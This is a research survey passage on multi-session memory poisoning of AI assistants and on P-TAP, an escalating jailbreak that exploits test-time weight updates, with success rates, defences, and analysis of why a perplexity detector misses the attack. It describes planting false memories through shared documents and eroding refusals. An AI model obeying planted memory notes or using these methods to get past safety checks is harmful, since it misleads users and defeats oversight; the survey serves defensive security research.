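Testers could also repeat the milestone tests at different stages of use. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, saved snapshots of agents' memories after different amounts of ordinary work and ran the same test questions on each, without letting the tests add to the memory. Violations caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew. For a clean sheet, repeating the tests this way would show whether success probabilities measured on a fresh agent still hold after use, but only for the histories in the snapshots, and an attacker can create a different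 one.

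## Sleeper memories: attacks that span several sessions

Many assistants keep notes about their users, so that a new conversation doesn't have to start from nothing. The notes sit in a memory store, a file or database outside the model, and the model's weights stay fixed. A note passes through five steps:

1. The system selects something worth keeping from a conversation, such as the user's dietary restrictions.
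2. It writes this down as a short text. In some assistants, the chat model does this itself by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and writes the notes.
3. The store keeps the note, sometimes after merging it with others or linking it to them.
4. In a later session, the system retrieves notes that seem relevant to the user's new request.
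5. It places them in the model's context, next to the request.

Memory systems usually retrieve notes by similarity. As Piehl, Xi and colleagues explain in *ER-MIA* (2026), the system turns the request and every note into vectors, then picks the k notes whose vectors are closest in direction to the request's. This similarity reflects a note's topic but not whether the note is true. Other systems ask a language model to choose the notes, or put all of them in the context.

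*Hidden in Memory* writes the process as two equations. If M is the store and U the user's input in the first session, including any attached document, then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

W writes new notes, R retrieves them and G generates the reply y to a later input U′. The first input does not appear in the second equation, so it can affect the later reply only through the store.

### From turns to sessions

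When an assistant has a memory store, an attacker can search over sessions as well as turns. Text planted in one session may take effect weeks later, in a session the attacker can't see. The attacker needn't be the user. In most of the attacks below, the attacker controls a web page, email or document, and the user innocently asks the assistant to read it. The user later triggers the harm with an ordinary request.

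The attack has to get through three stages. Suppose a web page about mental arithmetic tries to make an assistant save a note that its sums are usually wrong. The assistant saves the note with probability 0.8. When the user asks for 17 + 25 in a later session, the system retrieves the note with probability 0.5. With the note in its context, the assistant retracts its correct answer with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the last two are conditional on the stages before them, so the chance of a retraction is

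0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

A tester could truthfully report a success rate of 70% among retrieved notes, 35% among saved notes or 28% overall.

A saved note can also affect several later sessions. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of saving the note, and the user asks for a sum in five later sessions. If each session has an independent 35% chance of a retraction once the note is in the store, the chance of at least one retraction is 0.8 × (1 − 0.65^5) = 71%. Five separate attacks with a 28% chance each would reach 81%. The chance is lower with a single note because the assistant saves it once or not at all, so even an unlimited number of later sessions can't raise the total above 80%.

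Papers calculate attack success rates in different ways. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that write the planted instruction to memory, whatever happens afterwards. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) list an attack called InjecMEM that succeeded 76.6% of the time when the system retrieved the planted note, but 35.6% of the time overall.

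### Planting a false memory in a document

*Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026, measures all three stages. Its attacker can add text to a document that the user will share with the assistant, but can't see the model's weights, its system prompt, the memory store or any later conversation. The attacker tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a rule for handling files.

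The researchers used a language model to search for one piece of text that would work in many documents and with many false memories. The model proposed candidates, tested them on a stand-in model and revised them using critiques of the failures. A separate step reworded the false memories to make them easier to retrieve.

The test covered six models from the first half of 2026, all of which their developers have since followed with newer ones. It used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does. When the chat model wrote its own notes, it saved between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about the user. It saved between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of the memories meant to change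 an agent's actions. Using a separate memory manager lowered the rate for every model, because the false information then had to get past two programs.

For the later stages, the researchers started new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were closely related to the planted memory. The researchers tested personal memories through conversations of three to six turns, and action memories through tasks in a simulated environment with tools.

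In the best-known result, planted memories led to the intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations where the memory was already in the agent's context and the task was related to it. On unrelated tasks, the range was 6–17%. Lin and colleagues warn that the 60–89% figure is not an end-to-end rate. The paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate, but the measured retrieval rate on related tasks was 94–98%.

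An appendix table gives the end-to-end rates for five of the models on related agent tasks. The rates come from 100 attempts per model, with another language model choosing which notes to retrieve.

| Target | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
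| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate in the fourth column but by far the lowest overall rate. It saved only three of the 100 planted memories, and all three worked, so its protection came almost entirely from the writing stage. False personal memories succeeded against it far more often, with an overall rate of 52% on related requests.

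The overall rate on unrelated agent tasks was at most 5%. The paper also estimates that Gemini's rate on these tasks would be 27.5% if the system retrieved notes by similarity, a method that retrieved every planted note. That estimate is probably too high, because it is based on how often the model acted on a note in the 12 cases where it had chosen to retrieve one, and these were presumably the most relevant cases. When the researchers put every note in the context and measured the rate directly, it was 7% for Gemini.

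In manual tests on public chat services, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These tests used attacks that had already succeeded, so they show that the weakness exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

### Following one planted text through many sessions

*Hidden in Memory* tests one later session at a time, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) follows an agent through a whole series. The benchmark has 155 series of 3 to 60 task sessions, covering office work, travel, banking and team chat. In each session, the agent retrieves notes, does a task and writes new notes. In one session, usually the first, the researchers plant text in something the agent reads through a tool, such as an email. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks.

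They compared five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM keeps notes with links between them.
- Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them.
- Letta has several layers, including a core memory that the agent always sees.
- Mem0 extracts short facts.
- Memora links extracted facts to records of the sessions they came from.

Two of the benchmark's metrics describe the agent's later behaviour. Behavioural reach is the share of series in which the agent does what the planted text was meant to make it do in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which this happens. If two series have ten later sessions each, and the agent does this in three sessions of the first series and none of the second, behavioural reach is 50% and task-level reach is 15%. Both metrics exclude the session where the agent first reads the text, because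 it could do this there without using its memory.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and all tasks from one area, simple planted texts had a behavioural reach of 15–46%, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues then had a language model revise the texts for each memory system using feedback from practice runs, which raised the range to 30–71%.

The attacks rarely failed because the text wasn't stored. Graphiti stored the simple text in 98% of series but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the exact text in its record of the session, but its search returned only extracted facts, which omitted the text. With Letta, the attack was weakest at the last stage, getting the agent to obey the retrieved text. Revising the text raised Letta's retrieval rate only from 65% to 72%, but when the text was retrieved, the agent obeyed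 it in 64% of sessions, up from 24%.

Planted text can also multiply, because when the agent obeys it, the memory system may record what the agent did and so add another note supporting the instruction. After revision, 54% of the Letta sessions that retrieved planted material included notes beyond the original, up from 23%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes make an instruction look like established practice. If so, each success makes the next more likely, and success no longer has the fixed cap that a clean sheet requires.

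### Why an empty memory is a poor test

Most of these series began with an empty store. In another test, Yang and colleagues filled the agent's memory with 38 to 62 harmless chat sessions, about 48 on average, before running 31 series that mixed all four areas. They ran each series with four different attack goals, for 124 runs per memory system. The table compares these runs with runs of the same series without the earlier chats.

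| Memory system | Retrieval, empty start | Retrieval, after about 50 chats | Behavioural reach, empty start | Behavioural reach, after about 50 chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The earlier chats weakened the attack on every system, mainly at retrieval, where the planted text had to compete with hundreds of harmless messages. If a store holds only five notes, a system that returns the five most similar will always return a planted one. Writing to memory changed by no more than about three percentage points. *Hidden in Memory* also found that existing notes usually made little difference to whether an assistant saved a false one.

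An empty start can therefore exaggerate the risk, and it can also rank systems wrongly. Letta had the highest task-level reach of the five without the earlier chats, at 14.3%, and the lowest with them, at zero. (If the 124 runs were independent, zero successes would still allow a behavioural reach of up to 2.9%, by the formula used for C3LLM. They share 31 task series, so the true limit is probably higher.)

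How easily a memory store can be poisoned depends on its content as well as its size. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that having just six correct records about the subject of an attack made poisoning much harder. Retrieving more records made it easier again, with the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rising from 6% with three retrieved records to 38% with ten.

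A full store isn't always safer, though, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues' snapshots showed. In *Hidden in Memory*, Gemini's memory manager saved false personal memories at a rate of 19% without existing notes and 39% with them, and the researchers couldn't determine why. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' benchmark was also at a disadvantage because all its practice runs began with an empty memory. An attacker who practised against full stores might learn to write text that competes better with existing notes.

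### Filters at the writing stage

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before the system stores a note, when it retrieves one, or just before a note affects a decision. Filtering notes before they are stored could keep a bad note out of every later session, but the filter has to evaluate the note before anyone knows how the agent will use it.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how much this matters. Their benchmark, from July 2026, has 1,227 cases checked by hand, which they ran on ten models and three kinds of memory store. It divides attacks into three types, which the arithmetic example can illustrate:

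- **Direct corruption** uses one note that is wrong by itself, such as "17 + 25 is 43".
- **Compositional corruption** spreads the error over several plausible notes. One might record that the user's club scores its games by the Ashby rule, and another that the Ashby rule adds one to every total. Asked for a club score of 17 + 25, the assistant answers 43.
- **Dormant corruption** uses a note that has no effect until a certain situation arises, such as an instruction to add one to every total in the end-of-month report.

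The table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker intended, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each note before writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination of writing, retrieval and anomaly defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

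The consistency check prevented 89% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56% of the compositional ones and 64% of the dormant ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that filters applied when notes are written inherently miss some attacks, because some notes become harmful only in combination or in a later situation.

This is better supported for compositional attacks than for dormant ones. The language model judge prevented 75% of the dormant attacks that succeeded without it, about the same as the 73% for direct attacks. A dormant note often states both its condition and its instruction in plain words, so a filter can read them before the condition arises. Dormant attacks still succeeded more often than direct ones after filtering, but their success rate had also been much higher before it.

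Compositional attacks work only if the system retrieves all the pieces together. Ranking notes by source reliability at retrieval cut the success rate of these attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, while the rate for direct attacks fell by less than two percentage points and the rate for dormant attacks by about five.

To check that the planted notes caused the bad behaviour, Gao and colleagues removed them from the retrieved set and ran the agent again. This corrected 89% to 96% of the corrupted replies, depending on the type of attack. For compositional attacks, they also measured how two notes i and j interact:

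Ω = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij

Δ_i is how much the reply changes when they remove note i alone, and Δ_ij is how much it changes when they remove both i and j. In the club example, removing either note restores the answer 42. If we count that change as 1, then Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either note were enough to cause the error, removing one would change nothing, and Ω would be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The average measured Ω was 0.18, so the notes tended to depend on each other. Removing notes in pairs also avoids the problem that interchangeable messages caused for He and colleagues' single deletions.

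Filters that read a note's content have a more basic limit, which is that a false statement can look exactly like a true one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found this after adding plain falsehoods to a memory benchmark. Its own defence, which ranked notes from untrusted sources lower at retrieval, did no better than no defence. *SMSR* (2026) instead requires every new entry to carry a cryptographic signature showing where it came from. This reduced the success rate of unsigned attacks to zero, including one that had beaten a content filter every time, but it didn't stop entries with a valid signature. Signatures may not help much when an assistant is tricked into writing the note itself, unless the system also records which document the assistant was reading.

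Attackers can also adapt to a defence. In *Hidden in Memory*, Kimi K2.6 saved 95.0% of false personal memories, but an optimised safety instruction cut this to 6.2%. When the researchers searched for attacks again with the instruction in place, the share rose to 64.6%.

### Searching over sessions

None of these studies searches over the whole sequence of sessions. *Hidden in Memory* searches for the text to plant in one document and scores candidates by whether the target saves the memory. Yang and colleagues come closer, because their optimiser scores each text by what the agent does over many later sessions, but it changes only the text, not the order of the sessions or the point of insertion. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) searches a fixed set of changes to the memory store for the one that does the most damage afterwards.

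The other benchmarks test fixed sequences prepared in advance. Gao and colleagues write the pieces of each compositional attack beforehand. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), the agent meets the planted instruction in one session, and a legitimate task may trigger it in another. *Bad Memory* (2026) runs the same attack before and after a harmless session to see whether it persists.

A full search would choose what to plant in each session based on what had happened so far. The number of sessions this needs grows quickly. An attacker with three pieces of text and ten sessions, planting at most one piece per session, has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to place them. Trying each placement once takes 7,200 sessions, and testing different wordings or repeating trials to account for random replies would take more. An outside attacker also gets little feedback, because they usually can't see the memory store or the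 later sessions, so they would have to practise on a copy of the system.

Letta's score of zero after 50 chats therefore applies only to an attacker who plants a single text. It gives little assurance against one who can send another document the following week.

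## P-TAP: conversations that change the model's weights

Test-time training changes a model's weights, whereas the planted notes in the previous section change only what the model reads. It runs a few training steps on the text a user sends so that the model predicts similar text better. Developers hope this will help with unfamiliar tasks and long documents. But a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also comes from training, so later changes to the weights might undo some of it.

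### Updates that last for one request

In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues tested systems that restore the original weights after every answer. In their simplest test, the attacker sends a harmful request in plain words, and the model trains on the wording of the request before answering it. They tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 50 requests, sampling ten replies to each. The average ASR@10 was 4% without this training and 17% with it.

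The 17% figure uses each model's best result from four lengths of training, so reaching it would require an attacker to know which length suits each model. When every model is trained for the same length, the average is 12.9% after one training step, 9.7% after two, 7.4% after five and 5.7% after ten. One step tripled the average, and further steps removed most of that gain.

The models also differed widely. Qwen2.5 7B went from 2% to 38% and Llama 3 8B from 2% to 22%, while Gemma 7B never rose above its starting rate of 10%. The two largest models changed little, with Llama 3 70B rising from 4% to 8%, or two more requests out of 50, and Qwen3 32B staying at 2%. The researchers adapted these two models' training settings from smaller models instead of tuning new ones, so size may not be the reason they changed so little.

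Attackers with more control over the training did far better. The average ASR@10 reached 95% when they could supply a few training examples and 93% when they could influence how the reply begins. Putting the same examples in the conversation without training on them gave only 10.9%, so nearly all of the examples' harmful effect came from changing the weights.

Training on so little text can also break a model, so that it echoes the prompt or follows a confident opening with gibberish. The 13-point overstatement by judges comes from a test in which Antonelli and colleagues added 50 such outputs to 300 replies that people had labelled. Their standard judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The size of this fall depends on how many broken outputs they added. If they had added 100 and the judge had misclassified them all, its accuracy would have been 68%. The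 success rates above exclude replies that a separate check found to be broken.

Another form of test-time training uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and learns to give that answer more often. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this tends to strengthen whatever the model already does. When they mixed harmful requests into a stream of maths problems, five small models mostly learned to refuse more. They think this is because refusals tend to end in the same words, so a refusal easily becomes the most common answer, while harmful replies vary.

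By contrast, mixing in ordinary, harmless instructions raised the attack success rate on all five models by 2 to 16 percentage points, apparently because the models learned to comply with requests in general. Prompts that combined a harmful request with a maths problem could raise the rate further.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar decline in agents that train themselves on their own output, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They propose a short round of safety training afterwards as a remedy.

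### A service that trains on its users' messages

In the service that Feng and colleagues study, each session begins with an adapter that has no effect, and the service deletes it at the end. One turn goes like this:

1. The user sends a query q_t.
2. The target answers, using the history C_t and the adapter as the previous turn left it: r_t ~ p(reply | C_t, q_t, φ_{t−1}).
3. The service takes one training step to make the words of q_t more predictable, which changes the adapter from φ_{t−1} to φ_t.
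4. The service adds the query and reply to the history, and the next turn starts with the new adapter.

In an ordinary chat, a message affects later replies only through the history. Here it also affects them through the adapter, and the user writes all the training data. The service gives more weight to messages that the model assigned low probability. The weight is proportional to e^s, where s is the average negative log probability of the message's tokens, so a message with s = 4 counts 2.7 times as much as one with s = 3.

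P-TAP, short for Progressive Test-Time Adaptation Poisoning, is an attack on this service that Feng and colleagues published in November 2026. Before the session, a separate language model writes 12 queries that escalate from a harmless request to the harmful one, as in Foot-in-the-Door. The service trains the adapter on the first 11, and the test ends when the target answers the twelfth. To make the target retract a correct sum, the queries might begin with the history of pocket calculators, move on to a story about a calculator that gets 17 + 25 wrong, and end by asking the target to say that 42 is incorrect.

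It isn't obvious why learning to predict questions should make a model more willing to answer them. Feng and colleagues offer an approximate argument. For a possible reply y to the final query, with the history held fixed,

log p(y | trained adapter) − log p(y | no adapter) ≈ sum over turns 1 to 11 of Δφ_t · ∇log p(y)

Here Δφ_t is the change in the adapter at turn t, and ∇log p(y) is the direction that would raise the probability of y fastest. A term is positive if the update points partly in that direction. If each of the 11 updates adds 0.1, log p(y) rises by 1.1 and the reply becomes about three times as likely.

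The developers of the update rule found that training on a question usually makes its matching answer more likely. P-TAP's later queries closely resemble the final one, so training on them should also make an answer to the final query more likely. This argument is an approximation that holds only for small changes, and experiments that vary the training text provide better evidence.

### The same queries with updates on and off

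To measure what the updates add to an escalating attack, Feng and colleagues ran every sequence twice, once with updates and once with the adapter frozen in its initial state. They used 100 harmful goals and four models. For the ASR, the model gave one reply per goal, always picking the most probable next token. For the ASR@10, it gave ten randomly sampled replies to the final query.

| Target | ASR, updates off | ASR, updates on | ASR@10, updates off | ASR@10, updates on |
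|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates raised the ASR by 13.00 percentage points and the ASR@10 by 22.25. In one pair of conversations from the paper, the final query is a request for a series of social media posts claiming to prove that global warming is a hoax. Without updates, Qwen3-8B declined and offered a factual version. With updates, it wrote the posts, then added a note that they weren't meant to be accurate. The judge scored the first reply 2 out of 10 and the second 8.

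Updates made some goals achievable that had previously failed in all ten tries, including at least 31 on Llama 3.1 8B. These new successes were less reliable. Among goals that succeeded at least once, about 72% of the sampled replies were harmful without updates and 54% were harmful with them.

An ordinary user couldn't reproduce the ten tries exactly, because asking again would trigger another update and leave the first attempt in the history.

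### Separating the adapter from the history

Updates also change the target's replies during the session. Those replies stay in the history, so by the final turn the two versions of a session differ in both transcript and adapter. Feng and colleagues separated these effects on Qwen3-8B by combining each kind of history with the original weights and with the trained adapter. They also sent the final query by itself. Each cell gives the ASR, then the ASR@10.

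| History before the final query | Original weights | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| From the session without updates | 59%, 67% | 66%, 71% |
| From the session with updates | 60%, 80% | 73%, 85% |
| None | 1%, 5% | 8%, 35% |

(In this test the service skipped updates on messages that the model found easy to predict. That rarely happened, and it changed the main results by at most four points.)

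The trained adapter raised both rates with every history, so the weight changes have an effect of their own. But most of the risk came from the conversation. With the original weights, the escalating history raised the ASR from 1% to 59%, and the weight changes added another 14 points.

Much of the updates' effect on ASR@10 also came through the conversation history. The trained adapter alone raised ASR@10 from 67% to 71%, while the changed history alone raised it to 80%. If a provider deleted the adapter just before the final query, ASR@10 would therefore still be 80%, because the transcript would contain replies that the adapter had helped to produce. Deleting the transcript and keeping the adapter would leave ASR@10 at 35%, compared with 5% in a fresh session.

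The adapter's effect was narrow. Without a history, it raised the ASR on its own session's final request from 1% to 8%, but the rate on the other 99 requests was only 2.1%. The training examples in Antonelli and colleagues' tests had a much broader effect. Those from one category of harm nearly always pushed the ASR@10 above 85% in the other categories too.

### Which text does the damage

Feng and colleagues next let the target answer the usual queries, but trained the adapter on substitute texts that never entered the history. The table gives the ASR@10.

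| Target | No updates | P-TAP's own queries | Harmless text, same topic | Harmful queries, different topic | Harmless text, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% | 64% | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 85% | 66% | 74% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 51% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19% | 43% | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| Average | 43.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% | 48.3% | 43.5% |

Training on harmless text made no difference on average, even when the text was on the same topic as the final request. Harmful queries on another topic raised the rate on all four models, but only by 2 to 6 points. The full effect required text that was both harmful and on topic.

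This result also makes judge errors an unlikely explanation for the gains. The judge agreed with people on 192 of 200 replies, and all eight of its mistakes were false alarms. If updates raised the measured success rate by producing more of the broken text that causes false alarms, training on other text should have raised it too.

Antonelli and colleagues conclude that test-time training is enough to erode safety by itself. But in their simplest test, the model trained on the harmful request it was about to answer. The substitution experiment suggests that the text's content matters a great deal, at least when the service takes one small step per message. Content may matter less for other kinds of update, since harmless instructions made models more compliant in Khattar and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests.

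The order of the queries also matters. Feng and colleagues shuffled the first 11 queries, reversed them, or replaced them all with copies of the final request. The results are averages over the four models.

| First 11 queries | ASR@10, updates off | ASR@10, updates on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 43.8% | 66.0% | 22.3 points |
| Random order | 27.3% | 46.3% | 19.0 points |
| Reverse order | 17.5% | 26.8% | 9.3 points |
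| Final request every time | 12.0% | 18.5% | 6.5 points |

Shuffling the queries hurt the attack even without updates, so much of the benefit of escalation comes from the conversation. Shuffling reduced the gain from updates by only about three points, which suggests that an adapter can learn from the same queries in a jumbled order. Reversing the queries cut the gain by more than half, possibly because the adapter learned the harmful text first and later updates on harmless text partly overwrote it.

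Repeating the final request resembles Antonelli and colleagues' simplest test, spread over a whole session. It raised the ASR@10 from 4% to 26% on Llama 3.1 8B, but by at most two points on the other models. Any refusals also build up in the history as the request is repeated, which may hide some of the adapter's effect.

### Attacks that gain nothing from updates

Updates didn't help every multi-turn attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with an analogy-based attack. This attack gets the target to write something harmless, has it reuse the structure for other harmless subjects, and names the harmful subject only in the fifth and last message. With updates on, the ASR@10 stayed at 49% on Qwen3-8B, rose from 42% to 46% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 49% to 50% on Llama 3.1 8B, and fell from 64% to 48% on Gemma.

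They also tested ActorBreaker, using one prepared sequence of five queries for each of 200 goals. Turning on updates changed its success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points on any model or measure.

Feng and colleagues attribute the first result to what the adapter learned. The analogy attack sends nearly the same instruction several times, so the updates mostly teach the model to predict that instruction. In both attacks, the queries before the last one also avoid explicitly harmful content. But both attacks make only four updates before the final request, while P-TAP makes 11, so some of the difference may come from the amount of training. A longer ActorBreaker sequence could test this.

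The analogy attack also changes how much danger the updates seem to add. It used the same 100 goals as P-TAP, so we can suppose that the attacker picks whichever of the two has the higher ASR@10 on each model:

| Target | Better attack, updates off | Better attack, updates on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% (P-TAP) | 85% (P-TAP) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% (P-TAP) | 85% (P-TAP) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% (analogy) | 51% (P-TAP) |
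| Gemma 4 E4B | 64% (analogy) | 48% (analogy) |

For this attacker, turning on updates adds 5 percentage points on average instead of 22, and Gemma becomes harder to attack. The matched comparison measures how much updates help one particular set of queries, not how much they help the best available attacker, who may have a better method for a model with fixed weights. The gap could also widen again if someone designed a stronger attack around the updates.

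### Screening messages and checking weights

A provider can check the text before the adapter learns from it, or check the adapter afterwards. Feng and colleagues tried both.

The first check ran a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, on each of the first 11 queries and ended the session at the first one labelled unsafe. The classifier flagged all 100 sequences before the final request. The first flag came at turn 6.56 on average, so the model had typically been updated five or six times by then.

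This is a strong result against P-TAP as it stands, but the attack isn't designed to avoid detection, and its queries become openly harmful well before the end. The researchers also report no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many ordinary sessions the classifier would interrupt.

Queries that look harmless might pass the classifier, but the two attacks with less explicit queries gained little or nothing from updates. An attacker may therefore face a trade-off, because the text that trains the adapter most effectively is also easy to recognise. It's too early to rely on this, because an attacker could look for harmless-looking queries that still have a harmful effect. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless examples, chosen because they resembled harmful ones inside the model, substantially increased harmful compliance.

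The second check was a detector that Antonelli and colleagues had designed. It uses perplexity, which is e^s in the notation above and measures how surprising a text is to the model. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant answer. If training has made the model more willing to comply, those answers should surprise it less. The detector calculates

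d = (average fall in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the falls)

and raises an alarm if d is above a threshold. In Antonelli and colleagues' own tests, it caught every attack that supplied harmful training examples, with false alarms on at most 2% of harmless requests.

The detector raised no alarm in any of the 100 P-TAP sessions on Qwen3-8B, including the 73 in which the attack succeeded. The adapter's narrowness helps explain why. Suppose an update makes the model much more willing to answer one of the 100 requests and leaves the others unchanged. If the perplexity of that one answer falls by x, the average fall is x/100 and the standard deviation is x/10, so their ratio, d, is 0.1 however large x is. The threshold for Qwen3-8B was 0.77, so the detector, which looks for a consistent change over many requests, would miss this change.

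Feng and colleagues set a new threshold using half of their attack sessions and half of 400 harmless ones, but it flagged none of the remaining attacks. They also scored every update separately and took the highest score in each session. With the original threshold, this flagged 80% of the attack sessions but also 81% of the harmless ones.

### A search nobody has run

P-TAP's sequences are fixed, and the model that wrote them received neither the target's replies nor any information about the adapter. Nobody has yet optimised a sequence against the weight updates, so the measured success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against these models.

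Such a search looks computationally feasible. Each session takes 12 replies and 11 updates, so trying 50 sequences for each of 100 goals would take 60,000 replies and 55,000 updates per model. A branching search would also have to save a separate adapter for each branch. With access to the weights, a tester could use the formula for the change in log p(y) to choose queries whose updates should make compliance more likely.

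All four models are small open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones hardly changed in Antonelli and colleagues' simplest test. The experiments cover only a single session and a single update rule. An adapter that persisted across sessions would give an attacker more time, but it would also learn from whatever the user did in between.

The researchers built the services in these tests themselves. Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no company offered a dedicated interface for test-time training, although they could carry out their stronger attacks through a commercial fine-tuning service. On GPT-OSS 120B, the attacks that control the training data reached an ASR@10 of up to 100% through that service, but training on the prompt alone never succeeded.

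### Models with learned memory built in

Feng and colleagues attached adapters to models that were already trained. Other researchers design models that learn from their input as part of normal operation. *Titans* (2025) describes one of the best-known designs. A Titans model can attend directly to only a limited window of recent text. It stores older material in a memory module, a small neural network whose weights change as the model processes text.

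*It's All Connected* (2025) sets out the update rules of Titans and several related designs side by side. With the signs arranged so that each step reduces the error, the rule for Titans is

M_t = α_t M_{t−1} − S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} + θ_t ∇L(M_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

M is the memory, and k_t and v_t are a cue and a piece of content taken from the current text. L measures how badly the memory recalls the content from the cue. The factor α_t controls how much old memories fade, θ_t controls the size of the new step, and η_t controls how much of the previous steps carries over. Text that the memory recalls badly produces a larger change, similar to how surprising messages do in the service that P-TAP attacks.

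*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a system more like that service. Its language model keeps training on its context by predicting the next token, which compresses what it reads into its weights. Developers prepared the model for this during its original training. No experiment has settled whether that makes its updates safer or more dangerous than those of an added adapter. They might be safer because developers could do safety training with the updates running, but they might be more dangerous because the model depends on them more.

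As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that searches over sequences of messages against Titans or a similar architecture. Titans has also been hard to study because, as Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) report in *Titans Revisited*, the original had no public code and left important details unclear. They built their own small version and found that the memory module improved performance on several tasks. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the data, then slowly declined.

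Di Nepi and colleagues tested how well a small model filled in missing words in news articles, and found that new text barely changed its behaviour. This might mean that a Titans memory is hard to poison, but they ran no safety tests, and an attacker would choose text for its effect instead of using ordinary news articles.

The nearest evidence of an attack concerns Mamba, a design that compresses everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size. The weights stay the same, but the model can't look back at the text, so whatever the hidden state loses is gone. In simplified form, the state changes with each token x_t by the rule

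h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

where A_t and B_t depend on the token. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, show that a short phrase can make the model overwrite its state. If every token in the phrase kept only half of the old state, six tokens would leave less than 2% of it.

They tested this with true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts that the model had read before the phrase. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba 2.8B scored 0.24 without the phrase and averaged 0.09 across seven such phrases, used one at a time. SmolLM3 3B, an ordinary transformer that can look back at the text, stayed at 0.98 or above. Jamba, a much larger model that combines both designs, withstood these simple phrases but failed against some that the researchers had optimised.

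Le Mercier and colleagues point out that a model could forget safety rules the same way it can forget facts. Their tests used single prompts and measured recall and resistance to planted instructions, so they don't show whether a series of ordinary-looking messages could gradually erase such rules.

Adapting P-TAP to Titans will require a different control. Feng and colleagues could turn off the updates and leave the conversation intact. In Titans, the memory holds the parts of the conversation that no longer fit in the attention window, so freezing it would remove that history along with the learning. A tester could instead run an attack and a harmless conversation of the same length, wait until the earlier text has left the window, and send the same final request in both. Any difference between the responses would have to come from the memory, but the tester couldn't easily tell whether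 the memory had weakened the model's refusals or had only supplied content from the earlier conversation.
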